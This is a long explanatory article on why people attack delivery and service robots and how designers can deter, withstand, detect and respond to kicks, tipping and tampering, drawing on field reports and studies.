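| Money or online attention | A robot that gets up or goes quiet without fuss, so that the video is boring | Comic faces and voices, or publicity from the company about each attack |
| Low expected punishment | A clear notice that the company reports serious damage, which it then does | Threats that the company never carries out |
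| Seeing no mind | Competent movement that shows the robot has noticed people | Clumsy behaviour, which a pair of eyes does not make up for |
| Seeing a mind and wanting to dominate it | A neutral voice and a plain, machine-like appearance | Pleading, or a curt refusal that feels like a snub |
| Grievance against the owner | A short label giving the owner, the purpose and what happens to the footage, and a route that leaves room for wheelchairs | A friendlier face that ignores the complaint, or a bigger logo when people dislike the company |

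Some of these remedies conflict. Prominent cameras might deter a vandal who fears punishment, but they would alarm people who already suspect the robot of spying. A company could keep only the cameras the robot needs to steer, and explain in plain words on the robot how long the company stores the footage and who can see it. Bu and colleagues suggest a standard icon for this, like the recycling symbol on a bin. Any text should be short, because in the church, a large sign about data collection used such technical language that some people read it and left without speaking to the robot, while others saw them standing there and decided not to wait.

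A commuter in a hurry will be grateful if a robot moves aside, but the Osaka children found that they could make one turn back, which may have been why they enjoyed it. The robot could yield to people who are walking past and respond differently to anyone who keeps stepping into its path.

Whether to add humanlike features is the hardest design choice. They might help with people who would otherwise see only a box, but Ouellette did not find that they protected robots, and they could provoke someone who wants to humiliate something that resembles a person. A designer who wants people to see a robot as more than a box should therefore spend money on better steering before adding eyes. Bartneck and Hu's smart and stupid robots looked the same, but students thought the one that could follow a torch was more intelligent.

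## How to build a body that survives kicks, pushes and tampering

People will sometimes try to knock over even a robot that steers well and gives no offence. Serve Robotics says it builds its delivery robots to cope with this, but coping could mean staying upright, surviving the fall or getting up afterwards, and a robot can be good at one of these and bad at another. In Los Angeles, a passer-by named Jag Gonzalez found a delivery robot lying face down on the pavement with its wheels askew. It drove off once he had turned it over, but according to The Business Times it couldn't stand up by itself.

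### Size and shape

*Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu et al., 2024) covers pavement robots that weigh between 20 and 250 kilograms. Two people can throw a 20-kilogram robot into a bush, but probably not a 250-kilogram one. However, a bigger robot takes up more of the pavement, which gives people with wheelchairs and pushchairs a good reason to resent it. Size doesn't guarantee safety either. A stranger in Hayward knocked down a Knightscope K5, which is far bigger than a typical delivery robot.

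A big robot may also get less sympathy. In *Too big to be mistreated*, Lucas, Poston and colleagues (2016) had 80 people interact with a robot alongside an accomplice who treated it either aggressively or neutrally. The researchers expected people to think a large robot less capable of emotion than a small one, and therefore not to see it as mistreated. The results fitted both predictions. Participants considered verbal abuse to be mistreatment when the robot was the size of a child, but not when it was large.

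The experiment measured what onlookers thought of insults, so it can't show whether vandals prefer small robots. It is more relevant to whether bystanders will intervene. If people don't think a large robot is being mistreated, they may be slower to tell an attacker to stop, so a company that builds large robots should rely less on bystanders.

A flat lid at knee height is easy to sit on, as people in Philadelphia found. A sloping or domed lid would be harder to sit on but would leave less room for cargo such as pizza boxes.

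### Centre of mass

Whether a push topples a robot depends mainly on its weight, its width and the height of its centre of mass, the point at which its weight balances. Suppose someone pushes a box-shaped robot from the side. If it doesn't slide, it pivots on its far bottom edge. The push turns it over that edge, while its weight pulls it back. The near wheels leave the ground when the steady force reaches

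F = mgb ÷ p

where m is the robot's mass, g is the strength of gravity (9.81 m/s²), b is half the robot's width and p is the height of the push.

Lifting the wheels isn't enough, because the robot will rock back if the attacker lets go too soon. To fall, it must lean until its centre of mass is directly above the edge. The energy this takes is

E = mg(√(h² + b²) − h)

where h is the height of the centre of mass when the robot is standing. The part in brackets is how far the centre of mass has to rise.

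For a 35-kilogram robot that is 50 centimetres wide, with its centre of mass 25 centimetres above the ground and pushed at a height of 50 centimetres, the force is about 172 newtons and the energy about 36 joules. That force is roughly the weight of a 17-kilogram suitcase, so most adults could manage it. The table shows how the force and energy change when the designer alters one thing at a time. Its last column gives the energy needed to set the robot upright from its side.

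| Design | Force to start tipping | Energy to tip over | Energy to set upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 172 N | 36 J | 36 J |
| Centre of mass lowered to 15 cm | 172 N | 49 J | 14 J |
| Width increased to 60 cm | 206 N | 48 J | 31 J |
| Mass doubled to 70 kg | 343 N | 71 J | 71 J |

Lowering the centre of mass doesn't change the force needed to lift the wheels, because h doesn't appear in the first formula, but the robot then has to lean about 59 degrees before it falls, instead of 45. This helps most against a quick kick, which may have enough force to lift the wheels but too little energy to tip the robot over. Fox News reports that the Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia fell only at the second kick. Perhaps the first was weaker, or the robot was still rocking when the second one landed.

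The cheapest way to lower the centre of mass is to put the battery and motors at the bottom, but this places heavy, expensive parts close to puddles and kerbs. Making the robot ten centimetres wider increases the energy needed to tip it over by almost as much, and also increases the force needed, but it leaves other people less room to get past.

The calculation assumes a rigid robot on level ground that pivots without sliding. The original robot will pivot this way only if the friction between its tyres and the pavement can reach at least half its weight (b ÷ p). On ice it would probably skid sideways before it tipped. Soft suspension makes the robot easier to tip because the body leans before the wheels lift. A kerb or slope that already tilts the robot has the same effect. A person can also keep pushing, or hook a hand under the edge and lift. No sensible arrangement of batteries will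 stop a determined adult from tipping over a 35-kilogram robot, so the designer should plan for it to fall.

### Shells and replaceable parts

A thicker shell protects against dents and cracks, but it may cost more than the repairs it prevents. Suppose it costs $2,000 per robot and saves a $100 panel in every damaging attack. If there is one such attack per 1,000 trips, the shell saves an average of 10 cents a trip and takes 20,000 trips to pay for itself. At ten trips a day, that is about five and a half years, and the company will probably want a newer robot by then.

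Replaceable panels are cheaper, but they leave the robot out of service until a technician arrives, and if a technician can remove a panel in a minute, a vandal may need only slightly longer. They also don't protect the parts underneath. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts robots with people, who protect the head first when they fall and may sacrifice an arm. People are mostly covered in soft tissue that heals, whereas a commercial robot is made of rigid metal, and a single broken wrist or knee can put it out of service.

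For humanoids, padding looks better than armour. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the PM01, a 42-kilogram humanoid, with a material that bends easily under slow pressure but stiffens in under a millisecond when hit. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight onto samples from one metre, a 6-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons, and a 12-millimetre layer cut it to 11.2.

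The researchers then simulated 1,300 falls to see where the robot would hit the ground. The worst impacts were on its sides, especially the outer limbs, hips and torso panels, and the pattern matched the damage on scrapped robots. They put the padding there instead of spreading it evenly, which kept the weight down and left the joints free to move. Without padding, one or two hard falls cracked the humanoid's housings, damaged its circuit boards or jammed its motors. With padding, it survived more than 30 in a row without visible damage.

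This is a large improvement, though several of the researchers work for EngineAI, the company that makes the robot. They tested falls rather than attacks with tools, and a cover soft enough to bend may be easy to slash. They also don't yet know how the material ages or copes with the heat and damp an outdoor robot would face.

### Sensors and locks

Sensors are harder to protect than panels because anything in front of a camera or lidar unit can spoil its view. Wang and colleagues left their sensors exposed. Oravec points out that seemingly minor tampering can have a large effect because robots often rely on delicate sensors. According to Fortune (2019), an early prototype of Serve's delivery robot had its lidar above and behind the storage bin, and its cartoonish eyes doubled as camera lenses. Combining the face and the cameras saves parts, but anyone who draws on the eyes as a joke also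 impairs the robot's sight.

A recessed lens behind a cheap, replaceable window can survive a knock that would break an exposed one, but the recess narrows the view and collects dirt. Duplicate sensors give the robot a backup if one fails. If each of two cameras failed on one trip in 100, independently of the other, both would fail on only one trip in 10,000.

A vandal can disable a camera and its backup at the same time. The tarp that people reportedly threw over the K5 in San Francisco would have covered a second camera too. Spare sensors work better if they differ in type and location, since a sticker over a lens won't stop an ultrasonic sensor near the wheels from detecting a wall. The sensors that still work can get the robot to a safe stopping place, but it should not continue across a busy road with half its sensors covered.

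The food bin and the electronics need different locks. The lock on the food bin only has to delay a thief, because if it is much stronger than the lid, the thief may break the lid instead. It also has to open reliably, or a customer who can't get their food may hit the robot. The hatch over the battery, computer and data ports needs a stronger lock, because the parts cost more than the food and someone who reaches a port might be able to alter the software.

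An emergency stop button should stay within everyone's reach, even though pranksters can press it, because stopping the robot when someone's foot is trapped under a wheel matters more than avoiding an interrupted delivery. Brakes keep people from wheeling the robot away, but a robot with locked wheels is more likely to tip when someone shoves it from behind, because it can't roll.

### Getting up again

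A wheeled robot on its side usually can't do anything about it, because its wheels are no longer pushing on the ground in a useful direction. A low centre of mass makes righting it easier as well as making it harder to topple. When the box-shaped robot lies on its side, its centre of mass is b above the ground, and to stand it up again, someone or something has to supply

mg(√(h² + b²) − b)

With the centre of mass at 25 centimetres this is 36 joules, but at 15 centimetres it is only 14.

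A motorised arm, or a lid that pushes against the pavement, can supply the energy to right a fallen robot. A designer can also round the shell and keep the weight low, so that the robot rolls upright like a weighted toy, or let the wheels stick out above and below the body, so that it can drive either way up. Driving upside down suits a robot carrying tools better than one carrying food that can spill. An arm adds weight, can pinch fingers and may break in the fall or jam against a wall. A rounded shell needs room to roll. The extra mechanism may not be worth buying for a delivery company that has to refund the spilled order anyway.

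Without one, the robot depends on people to set it upright. An operator watching through its cameras can see that it has fallen but can't lift it, so an employee has to travel to the spot or somebody nearby has to help. Gonzalez said that the robot he rescued in Los Angeles wasn't the first he had righted. Three hours after that rescue, he saw a man kicking the same robot. In Philadelphia, the attackers themselves put the robot back on its wheels.

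This help is free, but a company can't schedule it. It's least likely late at night, and lifting gets harder as robots get heavier. If the 35-kilogram robot is 60 centimetres tall, a passer-by needs a force equal to the weight of about 15 kilograms to start lifting it by its top edge, or 9 kilograms with the lower centre of mass. Until somebody lifts it, the robot is an obstacle for people who may be unable to step round it. A handle and a short label showing where to lift would cost very little.

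Legged robots fall more easily, but they already have the limbs to get up. They can also reduce the damage before they land. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system, tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid, in which one program monitors the robot's movements and predicts when a fall is unavoidable. A second program then takes over and tries to spread the impact and keep it away from fragile parts. *AGILOped* (2025) presents an open-source humanoid with a simpler response to falling backward. The robot swings its arms behind it to reduce the impact, then pushes itself back onto its feet.

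The best evidence on kicks comes from Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*. They trained a single controller to walk, run and get up, using a simulation that started the robot in many fallen postures and knocked it about at random. The simulation also pulled the robot's head upwards at first, then reduced this help as the robot improved. The researchers then kicked the real robot, a 1.70-metre, 64.5-kilogram Tiangong 3.0.

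Researchers kicked the robot 47 times while it was standing still. It stayed up five times. In 34 cases it fell and got up again without help, taking about 2.6 seconds on average in the 30 falls they timed. The other eight kicks, about one in six, triggered an automatic hardware shutdown. The robot recovered from every fall in which its controller kept running. Ten more kicks while it was walking caused only one fall, from which it recovered. The researchers did not measure how hard they kicked, so these results don't show how much force the robot can withstand.

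Their simulations also show why a robot needs to learn more than one way of getting up, since an attack can leave it in a posture it wasn't trained on. A controller trained on a single get-up sequence always succeeded from the postures in that sequence, but only about half the time from random ones. The new controller succeeded from random postures 98.3 per cent of the time.

### When protecting the robot endangers people

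Many of these improvements could hurt someone. Wang and colleagues call rigid armour a vicious cycle, because it makes the robot heavier, and a heavier robot hits the ground and everything else harder, so it needs more armour. Padding avoids some of this. When their humanoid's arm hit a punching bag, padding cut the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. But that is still about the pressure of an 80-kilogram person standing on one square centimetre, so the padded arm may not be safe.

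A robot's weight matters more when the person it hits can't move. Suppose a robot at 5 miles an hour runs into a 15-kilogram child who is standing still. If the child is free to move and the two travel on together, a 35-kilogram robot puts about 26 joules into the collision. Doubling its mass raises this only to 31, because most of the extra energy stays in the robot's motion. If the child is against a wall, the collision absorbs all the robot's energy, and doubling the mass raises it from 87 joules to 175. Halving the speed cuts all four figures by three-quarters, so slowing down near people is a better safety measure than removing a few kilograms. A heavy robot is still more dangerous if it topples onto somebody.

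ISO 10218-2:2025, a safety standard for industrial robots, similarly distinguishes contact that clamps part of the body from contact that only pushes it away, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. The standard limits pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces. The Robot Report says the revised standard incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the separate document that used to contain these limits. The limits are a useful reference for designing a street robot, but they were meant for factories, where employers can train workers and keep children out.

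ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is closer to this case. In June 2026, a new edition was awaiting approval to replace the 2014 one. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. Before that revision, Paez-Granados, Gonon and colleagues had warned in *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* that safety requirements focused on a robot's users and often left out pedestrians. A person walking past hasn't agreed to use the robot and may not know how it moves, so designers should test collisions with passers-by even where a standard doesn't require it.

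Strong joints create the hardest conflict, because a humanoid needs them to get up but they can hurt people nearby. In simulated recoveries from random postures, the joints of Fu and colleagues' robot reached an average peak torque of 307 newton-metres. Half a metre from the joint, that torque produces a force of about 600 newtons, roughly the weight of a 60-kilogram person. The robot could accidentally injure someone leaning over it as it stood up.

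Its controller would not detect that person either, because it receives no camera images, only the robot's joint positions, its rotation, the direction of gravity and its commanded walking speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends checking the surroundings before a robot chooses a recovery movement, because some movements need more room than others. On a street, the check should cover people as well as walls. A robot that has just fallen may have a crowd around it, including the person who kicked it and someone who has bent down to help, so it should stay down until they have moved back.

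## How a robot can notice trouble and move away

A robot can avoid being kicked over by leaving before anyone kicks it. In 2015 Dražen Brščić, Hiroyuki Kidokoro, Yoshitaka Suehiro and Takayuki Kanda presented a system for doing this, which they developed and tried in the Osaka shopping complex where children had been mistreating their robot.

### The escape system in Osaka

The robot, a Robovie 2, patrolled the complex under remote control. Some of the children who blocked its way then punched, kicked or shook it, and a couple of times a child pounded its head with a bottle, according to IEEE Spectrum. Because unsupervised groups were mainly responsible, the researchers built a statistical model that estimates the probability of abuse from how long people have interacted with the robot, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. Height is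 a rough substitute for age, so the model works without identifying anyone.

To decide where the robot should go, the researchers combined this model with a simulator that predicts how pedestrians will move. If the risk is too high, the robot heads for a busier area or a taller person, where an adult might intervene. The following example shows the reasoning in simplified form, with invented probabilities:

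1. Two children about 1.2 metres tall have been standing in front of the robot for half a minute, and no adult is near.
2. The model puts the chance that abuse will start at 4 per cent in every ten seconds. Over the next minute, that adds up to 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 22 per cent.
3. The designer has set a limit of 15 per cent, so the robot looks for somewhere to go. Near an adult, the chance would be only 0.5 per cent in every ten seconds.
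4. The nearest adult is a woman ten seconds away, but the simulator predicts that she will leave ten seconds after the robot reaches her. The risk over the minute would still be about 19 per cent.
5. A café queue is twenty seconds away, and the people in it will probably stay. The risk on that route is 1 − 0.96² × 0.995⁴, or about 10 per cent.
6. The robot sets off for the queue and repeats the calculation as people move.

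Without the simulator, the robot might have followed the woman because she was closer. Going to the queue lowers the risk of an incident by about 12 percentage points, so a two-minute detour is worthwhile only if an incident would delay the robot's work by more than about 17 minutes. The detour is certainly worthwhile to prevent a broken neck joint, but not to avoid a child who stands in the way for a minute.

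In the real shopping complex, the system reduced the number of abuse cases. However, the robot had to interrupt its task to escape, so its work was still disrupted, as Nishiwaki and colleagues concede.

The rule about taller people also depends on who the attackers are. Three men slammed a delivery robot on the pavement in Sacramento, and a robot that ran to the nearest tall person might have run to one of them. There may also be no crowd to join around midnight, which is when somebody kicked over the Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia. A robot limited to 5 miles an hour can't outrun a teenager, so it has to leave early.

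### How abuse escalates

Other children's behaviour could provide an earlier warning. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) studied nine children who seriously abused a robot, from the first encounter until they left, and identified four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse.

They then looked for factors associated with each stage, using 12 hours of data on 522 children and 40 hours on 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Children were more likely to approach when other children were already there. Mild abuse by one child was associated with mild abuse by another, and the same was true of physical abuse. Children who were already hitting the robot tended to become more violent when others joined in or encouraged them.

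These are correlations, and friends who enjoy the same mischief may behave alike without copying each other. Even so, the Osaka model, which relied on time, crowding and height, might predict the next blow better if it also took into account whether one child had already started to hit the robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that abuse becomes very difficult to stop once many children are involved, and that Yamada's group suggested preventing the first child's first abusive act. That is difficult because the first act is often just standing in the robot's way, which people do innocently all the time.

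### Signals and how they mislead

In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) observed that young people at a public demonstration in South Korea were extremely curious about the robots and quite often treated them aggressively. They called this bullying, meaning improper and violent behaviour intended to cause damage or impede the robot. They urged designers to address it early because it could become a serious obstacle to the robots' use and safety. The observations are preliminary, and people may behave differently around a robot they pass every day.

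A robot can't directly observe the intention that this definition requires. In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researchers Anderson and Shumailov write that "a dog knows the difference between a kick and a stumble." A robot has to infer that difference from its sensors.

A humanoid can detect a push through proprioception, its measurements of its own joints and movement. *SixthSense* (2026) uses these measurements to estimate where a force is acting on a humanoid's body, without touch sensors. In one demonstration, a person pulls the robot's arm to ask it to stand up, and it does. If a robot treated every pull as an attack, it would back away from someone it was supposed to obey.

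*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) addresses the related problem of telling whether a robot arm has touched a person, a soft object or a hard one. A similar method might help a street robot distinguish a kick from a collision with a lamp post, but it would not distinguish a kick from a hug, because both are contact with a person. Engineers can also try to classify contact as intentional or unintentional, but this would not separate a kick from a friendly pat, which is also intentional.

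Sensitivity is another difficulty. *CoPRE* (2026), which detects weak contact on low-cost robot arms, gives each moment a contact score and reports contact only if several scores in a row reach a threshold. Suppose a robot takes 100 readings a second and random noise pushes 1 per cent of them over the threshold. If one high reading is enough, the robot will have about one false alarm a second. If it needs three in a row, it will have about one every three hours, assuming the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. That won't be true on cobblestones, where the shaking continues through many readings. The stricter rule would also miss a sharp kick that produced only two high readings.

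**Tilt.** A robot that leans suddenly may be going over a kerb, or it may have already fallen and someone like Jag Gonzalez, who turned over a delivery robot in Los Angeles, is handling it. If the movement brings a fallen robot closer to upright, the person is probably helping.

**A blocked path.** Somebody who stays in front of a robot may be looking at a phone, using a wheelchair with no room to turn, or protesting. The robot may also be causing the obstruction. When Shumailov tried to pass a Kiwibot near the Berkeley campus, it suddenly accelerated and kept bumping into him as he tried to avoid it, until he stepped off the pavement. A detector that measured only how long he was in the way might have classed him as the aggressor.

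**Covered sensors.** A robot can often tell that its camera is covered, but not whether anyone meant harm. Bu and colleagues saw people in Manhattan deliberately block the camera on a robotic bin to see how it would respond. Fog, mist or humidity can also leave a thin film on a lens that makes the picture hazy, according to *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset for testing how driverless cars cope with impaired sensors.

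In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) built a detector for paint, stickers and mud on a car's camera. They put artificial patches over 10 to 30 per cent of 5,000 driving images and trained a neural network to tell the patched images from clean ones, with 97 per cent accuracy. One of their five types of patch represents mud and debris, so even a correct alarm doesn't prove that somebody attacked the car.

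Choudhry and Das also tried to repair the pictures. With patches hiding parts of the pictures, a program that recognises objects found on average 59 per cent of what it found in the clean versions. When they used generative AI to fill in the larger patches, the figure was 34 per cent, because the AI invented plausible scenery instead of restoring what was there. Copying the missing part from an earlier clean picture raised the figure to 97 per cent, but it fell to 80 per cent if the two pictures were misaligned by two pixels. The method therefore suits a robot that has stopped. Even then it is risky, because an old picture can't show a child who has since walked into the hidden area. Choudhry and Das reject doubtful repairs and send a warning instead, so that the vehicle can rely on other sensors or drive more cautiously.

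Shouting is a poor sign of an attack, because it might also come from a football crowd or someone calling a friend. Swear words are little better, as William Gude's mostly good-humoured TikTok videos show. Reacting to words can also make things worse. Blair and colleagues studied a church robot that drew a sexist insult by ending a conversation.

Reading faces and body language may not solve these problems. Anderson and Shumailov think machines can recognise people's emotions at short range, but that doing so from a distance is technically and ethically problematic.

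### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 encounters are abusive, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them but also goes off in 5 per cent of harmless encounters. It will catch 9 of the 10 abusive encounters and go off in about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of about 59 alarms, or about 15 per cent, will be real.

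The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of encounters that are abusive, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. The table keeps d at 90 per cent and changes the other two.

| Abusive encounters per 1,000 | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
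| 10 | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Serve Robotics told Semafor that it had trouble on less than 1 per cent of trips. A robot may pass dozens of people on each trip, so the share of encounters that are abusive could be well below 10 in 1,000, and the first row is therefore not a pessimistic guess. The last row could apply where the robot already has reason to expect trouble, such as near a group of unsupervised children who have started to hit it.

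The same arithmetic applies to laboratory results. Choudhry and Das seem to have tested their detector on about as many images from covered cameras as clean images, and more than 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only one camera in 1,000 were covered, a detector that classified 97 per cent of each kind of image correctly would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one.

The robot would have fewer false alarms if it reacted only when two detectors went off. If both were like the one in the example and made their errors independently, the robot would catch about 8 of the 10 abusive encounters and have only two or three false alarms. But the errors won't be independent, because a toddler who hugs a robot blocks its path and bumps it at the same time, which could set off both detectors.

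### A harmless first response

Most people who set off an alarm will be innocent, so the robot's first response should be harmless. It could slow down, stop or give the person more room. A siren would be a poor first response because it would startle about 50 innocent people for every nine abusers. The robot should wait for further evidence of an attack before doing anything more forceful, including giving a spoken warning.

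Anderson and Shumailov reach a similar conclusion from computer security, where it is easier to detect an attack on a machine-learning system and respond by other means than to make the system immune. They suggest that a car that detects such an attack could sound an alarm and stop safely. They also suggest a standard hand sign for telling a robot to go away. Shumailov could have used such a sign to make the Kiwibot retreat without having to prove that the robot was at fault.

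Stopping can cause harm, though. A robot that freezes on a kerb ramp can trap a wheelchair user behind it, and one that freezes on a crossing may cause a crash. It should move off the ramp or crossing before stopping, if it can do so slowly and without touching anyone.

A human operator could check the alarms, but with 10,000 encounters a day, the detector in the example would produce about 585 of them. If each took 30 seconds to check, the operator would spend nearly five hours a day on them, mostly watching people who had done nothing wrong. After a few hundred false alarms, the operator might also start to dismiss real ones.

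### Missed deliveries and crowded pavements

A company whose robots abandoned the trip at every alarm would lose far more deliveries that way than to vandals. With the same detector and one encounter per trip, they would abandon about 59 deliveries in 1,000, while Serve's failures from all causes come to about 2 in 1,000. It makes more sense for a robot to pause briefly or detour round the block, and to turn back only when the evidence is strong.

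A robot that heads for a crowd can endanger the people in it. In *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) warn that mobile robots are particularly dangerous for children, elderly people and people with limited mobility. They imagine a robotic wheelchair in an airport that jerks forward to avoid a falling humanoid and rolls onto a frail person's foot.

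The evidence on injuries is mixed. The researchers cite experiments with robot arms which suggest that a robot heavier than 16 kilograms should almost stop near people. They also cite crash tests with dummies of children aged six and ten, in which robots of 80 to 200 kilograms, moving at up to 1.66 metres a second, had a low probability of causing even minor injury. But those tests measured injury to the head, neck and chest, not to a foot under a wheel, and the Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia can go faster, at about 2.2 metres a second. A robot should therefore escape at walking pace or below, and head for the edge of a crowd instead of the middle.

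### Profiling children and poor districts

The Osaka robot kept away from short people because children had done the damage there. Most short people near a robot mean it no harm, though a child loses little when it moves away. A height limit of 1.4 metres will also make a robot avoid many adults in wheelchairs, who can lose much more. If a delivery robot keeps retreating from the disabled customer who ordered the meal, the company is failing to serve that customer because of a trait that has nothing to do with abuse. A robot that responds to what people do, such as repeatedly stepping into its path, avoids most of this unfairness, though it has to wait a little longer before it reacts.

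Strait and colleagues suggest a more intrusive approach. If abuse of robots reflects a lasting trait, a robot might prevent it by tracking signs of personality and avoiding people it identifies as antisocial. If abuse reflects a passing mood, the robot could track mood instead. A company that labelled people antisocial could end up having its robots avoid someone for years because of one bad afternoon. To recognise that person again, it would also have to collect data on everyone who walks past.

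Avoiding whole neighbourhoods can also be unfair. Suppose robots make 10,000 trips in a rich district and suffer 20 attacks, and make 1,000 trips in a poor one and suffer four. The poor district's attack rate is twice as high, at 4 per 1,000 trips against 2, but four attacks are too few to be sure it is more dangerous. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from about 1 to 10 attacks per 1,000 trips. If the company pulls out, residents will lose the service and the company won't collect the data that could correct any mistake. It would do better to change the hours or avoid a particular corner, and send a human courier to addresses the robots can't reach.

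### Constant filming

A robot that watches for attackers has to watch everyone. *Chicago's Food Delivery Robots Face Lawsuits Over Facial Data Collection* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reports that Coco and Serve were sued for allegedly collecting biometric data without consent. The consultant Neely (2026), summarizing Mashable's coverage in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras*, writes that the suits allege the robots scanned customers' faces and hands, linked the scans to names and addresses, and used the data to train AI. One suit also alleges that remote operators could watch as this happened. Both companies deny the claims and say the data is for navigation. They call the allegations "frivolous", according to TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*.

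The allegations concern customers rather than vandals, and no court has ruled on them. But a company that added face or emotion recognition to catch attackers would invite the same complaint from every pedestrian.

Much of the detection described here can work without identifying anyone. The Osaka model needs only people's heights and positions and the length of the interaction, all of which a robot can measure with lidar. Impact and tilt sensors don't record faces. To keep evidence of an attack, a robot could hold the last 30 seconds of video in a loop that overwrites itself, and save it only after a hard blow or a fall. False alarms would still save some footage of innocent people, so the company should delete those clips as soon as someone has checked them.

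## What a robot can say or show to stop an attack

A robot that can't get away from an attacker can still speak, go quiet, or make enough noise for other people to notice. Some of these responses are meant to change the attacker's mind, and others to bring help from bystanders. They are inexpensive to add and unlikely to injure anyone. Researchers have tested most of them in laboratories or virtual reality, where the attacker is usually a volunteer or an actor, so it's hard to know how well they would work in a real attack on the street.

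### Signs and warnings

Selina Layer and Kathrin Pollmann have written a series of design patterns for Fraunhofer IAO, a German research institute. Each pattern briefly describes what a public robot should do in a particular situation, and three deal with mistreatment.

The mildest deterrent is meant for people who prod a robot to see what it can do. Layer and Pollmann, in *Preventing Exploration*, recommend a sticker with one of three messages: "I am under surveillance", "Please keep your distance. I am working!", or an emotional appeal from the robot's point of view. They consider the second the most effective at keeping people away. People like the design of the emotional sticker best, but it may tempt them to come closer. The surveillance sticker may be illegal in some countries if nobody is watching, and if somebody is, it confirms the fears of people who already think the robot is spying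 on them.

*How Can Signs on Public Robots Prevent Robot Bullying* (Pollmann, Layer and colleagues, 2026) tested signs of these three kinds on a cleaning robot in virtual reality. Participants said they were inclined to treat the robot well whichever sign they saw. Eye tracking showed that they looked most often at the emotional sign, which also made the robot seem the most humanlike. They understood the surveillance sign fastest, so it may suit a robot that passes people quickly. However, participants could guess from the signs which answers the researchers would approve of, and the study did not test how they would treat a real robot.

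*Reaction to physical assault*, by Layer and Pollmann, suggests that a robot respond to a first kick or punch by saying or displaying a sentence such as "Vandalism can have legal consequences" or "I don't like being damaged." Layer and Pollmann report that the two were about equally effective. The warning makes attackers think about the risk to themselves, while the complaint relies on their empathy, so each may work on people who would ignore the other.

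If the attacks are repeated or forceful, the robot should say "I will contact my control center" while a screen shows it making the connection. Layer and Pollmann, in *Reaction to vandalism*, report that this combination was significantly more effective than the alternatives. They label all three patterns "initially validated through empirical user studies" but publish no figures with them, so a designer can't tell how much more effective the combination was.

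This message would plausibly work better than a general legal warning, because prosecution is unlikely and months away, while somebody at a control centre could be watching within seconds. The threat has to be true, though. The Berkeley teenagers who kept harassing Kiwibots would soon have noticed if nobody ever answered. The operator could speak through the robot and mention something only a person watching would know, such as the colour of the attacker's jacket, which would be harder to dismiss than a recording.

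Another simulated study, *Please Be Nice* by Luo, Liu and colleagues, varied a robot's responses as the bullying became more severe. It found that empathetic spoken replies promptly reduced people's tendency to bully the robot. Threats and appeals have both done well in simulations, but that isn't enough to tell which works better on the street.

### When people laugh at the robot

The most useful field evidence comes from *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), which studied suspicion of overly generous robots rather than abuse. The researchers put a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid, on a table in various buildings at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. A hidden operator made it call out to passers-by and offer them a free cookie, sometimes with two dollars. In another condition, a man made the same offers. The passers-by didn't know they were in an experiment.

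Twenty-one people took cookies before the robot had spoken to them. Nine touched it uninvited, and eight of them pressed its power button repeatedly. Nobody stole from the man or touched him. The robot told people "Do not take a cookie without my permission" or "Do not touch me". Two people quickly walked away. Most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to tell them to stop.

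The robot's words may have encouraged people to keep pressing the button, but the study had no silent robot for comparison, so it can't show whether some would have kept pressing anyway. Taking a free cookie is also much less serious than throwing a robot off a bridge. Still, Lebrun and colleagues think funny protests may reward the abuser, as the Osaka robot's polite requests may have done.

People also found the robot easy to ignore. The researchers counted 388 people who noticed the robot calling and walked on, compared with 17 who did the same to the man. Some may not have realised the robot was talking to them, and others may not have known how to answer it. Either way, a spoken warning may have little effect on people who don't feel obliged to answer a robot.

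A recorded warning becomes more like a toy each time someone triggers it, so a robot should give the warning once and then do something else if the attack continues.

### Anger

*Expressing Anger with Robot*, by the Kyoto researchers Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, describes three kinds of robot anger, based on how ten members of their laboratory said they would react in an abused robot's place. The furious robot spun left and right, swung its arm, and shouted sentences such as "Get out of the way, now!" in a fast, high voice. The quietly angry robot looked down, clenched its fist and spoke in a low voice. The scolding robot wagged its hand and lectured people about bullying in language slightly too difficult for a child.

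The robot's software kept an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by two points for each second that somebody blocked the robot and fell by half a point for each second that nobody did. The robot showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95, so a child who stood in its way would see mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48. Once the score reached 100, the robot returned to normal behaviour after about 70 seconds without being blocked, and the score fell to zero after 200.

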